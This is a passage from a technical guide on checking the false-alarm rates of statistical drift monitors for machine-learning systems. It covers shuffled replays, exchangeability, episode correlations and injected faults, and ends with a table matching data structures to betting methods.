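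4. Compare the highest wealth in the true order with the highest wealth in each shuffled replay.
5. Repeat the shuffling with whole days, users or sites, keeping the episodes inside each one in order.
6. Give each episode one score, and measure the correlation between neighbouring episodes and between episodes that share a day, an operator or a user.

Shuffled episodes are exchangeable by construction, so 20 or more alarms in step 3 would point to a fault in the monitor or the model, such as a network that trains on an image before guessing. *The Premise Is the Problem* includes a similar control. On a shuffled stream, its complete system raised an alarm in all 60 runs, but in only 1 of 60 when the program was not allowed to tune its own settings. The program's learning had produced a trend in the scores that was not in the data.

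In step 4, if the episodes are exchangeable, the true order has only about a 1% chance of being among the ten highest of the 1,001 replays. A result that high means order matters. Step 5 helps locate the cause. If replays with shuffled days raise many alarms and replays with shuffled runs raise few, the dependence lies within days, and the monitor should bet once a day. If only the true order produces high wealth, the cause lasts longer than a day. It could be a season, wear or an unnoticed shift, and the operator needs other records to determine which.

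Estimating the correlations in step 6 takes many episodes. With 400, the estimated correlation between neighbouring episodes has a standard error of about 0.05, so a true value of 0.1 is barely detectable. In Mousavi and Reynolds's charts, a correlation of that size more than doubled the rate of false alarms. Grouping episodes by day can reveal weaker correlations, because with 20 episodes a day, a correlation of only 0.05 between episodes on the same day nearly doubles the variance of the daily mean.

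A single replay without alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm probability is low, because it is only one trial. Showing with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1% would take about 300 independent histories without an alarm. The monitor may also raise no alarms because it is too insensitive to detect anything. The operator should therefore add an artificial fault to some replays, such as a blurred lens from episode 200 onwards, and measure how long the monitor takes to detect it.

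| Structure of the data | Method | Guarantee on false alarms | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate episodes of images or text | One observation per episode, or averaged bets, with unused references | Exact, for unlimited monitoring | References run out |
| Separate episodes with numerical results | One score per episode in a conformal test martingale | Exact, for unlimited monitoring | Slow detection after a long quiet period, unless bets restart |
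| Episodes that share a day, user or site | One bet per day, user or site | Exact if those larger units are exchangeable | Too few units for a timely alarm |
| Episodes that follow a cycle | References from the same phase, or one bet per cycle | Exact if episodes in the same phase, or whole cycles, are exchangeable | References that miss a season |
| Interacting agents | One bet per network | Exact if networks are exchangeable | Hidden links between networks |
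| Two versions assigned at random | Anytime-valid comparison with one value per user or device | Exact or asymptotic, depending on the test | Repeated measurements counted as independent |
| Scores from an AI judge | A second test on human-scored anchors | Sum of the two tests' limits | Correlated messages from one conversation |
| One stream without episodes | Forecast errors, blocks or long-run variance | Depends on the assumed limit to dependence | Slow normal variation mistaken for a shift |
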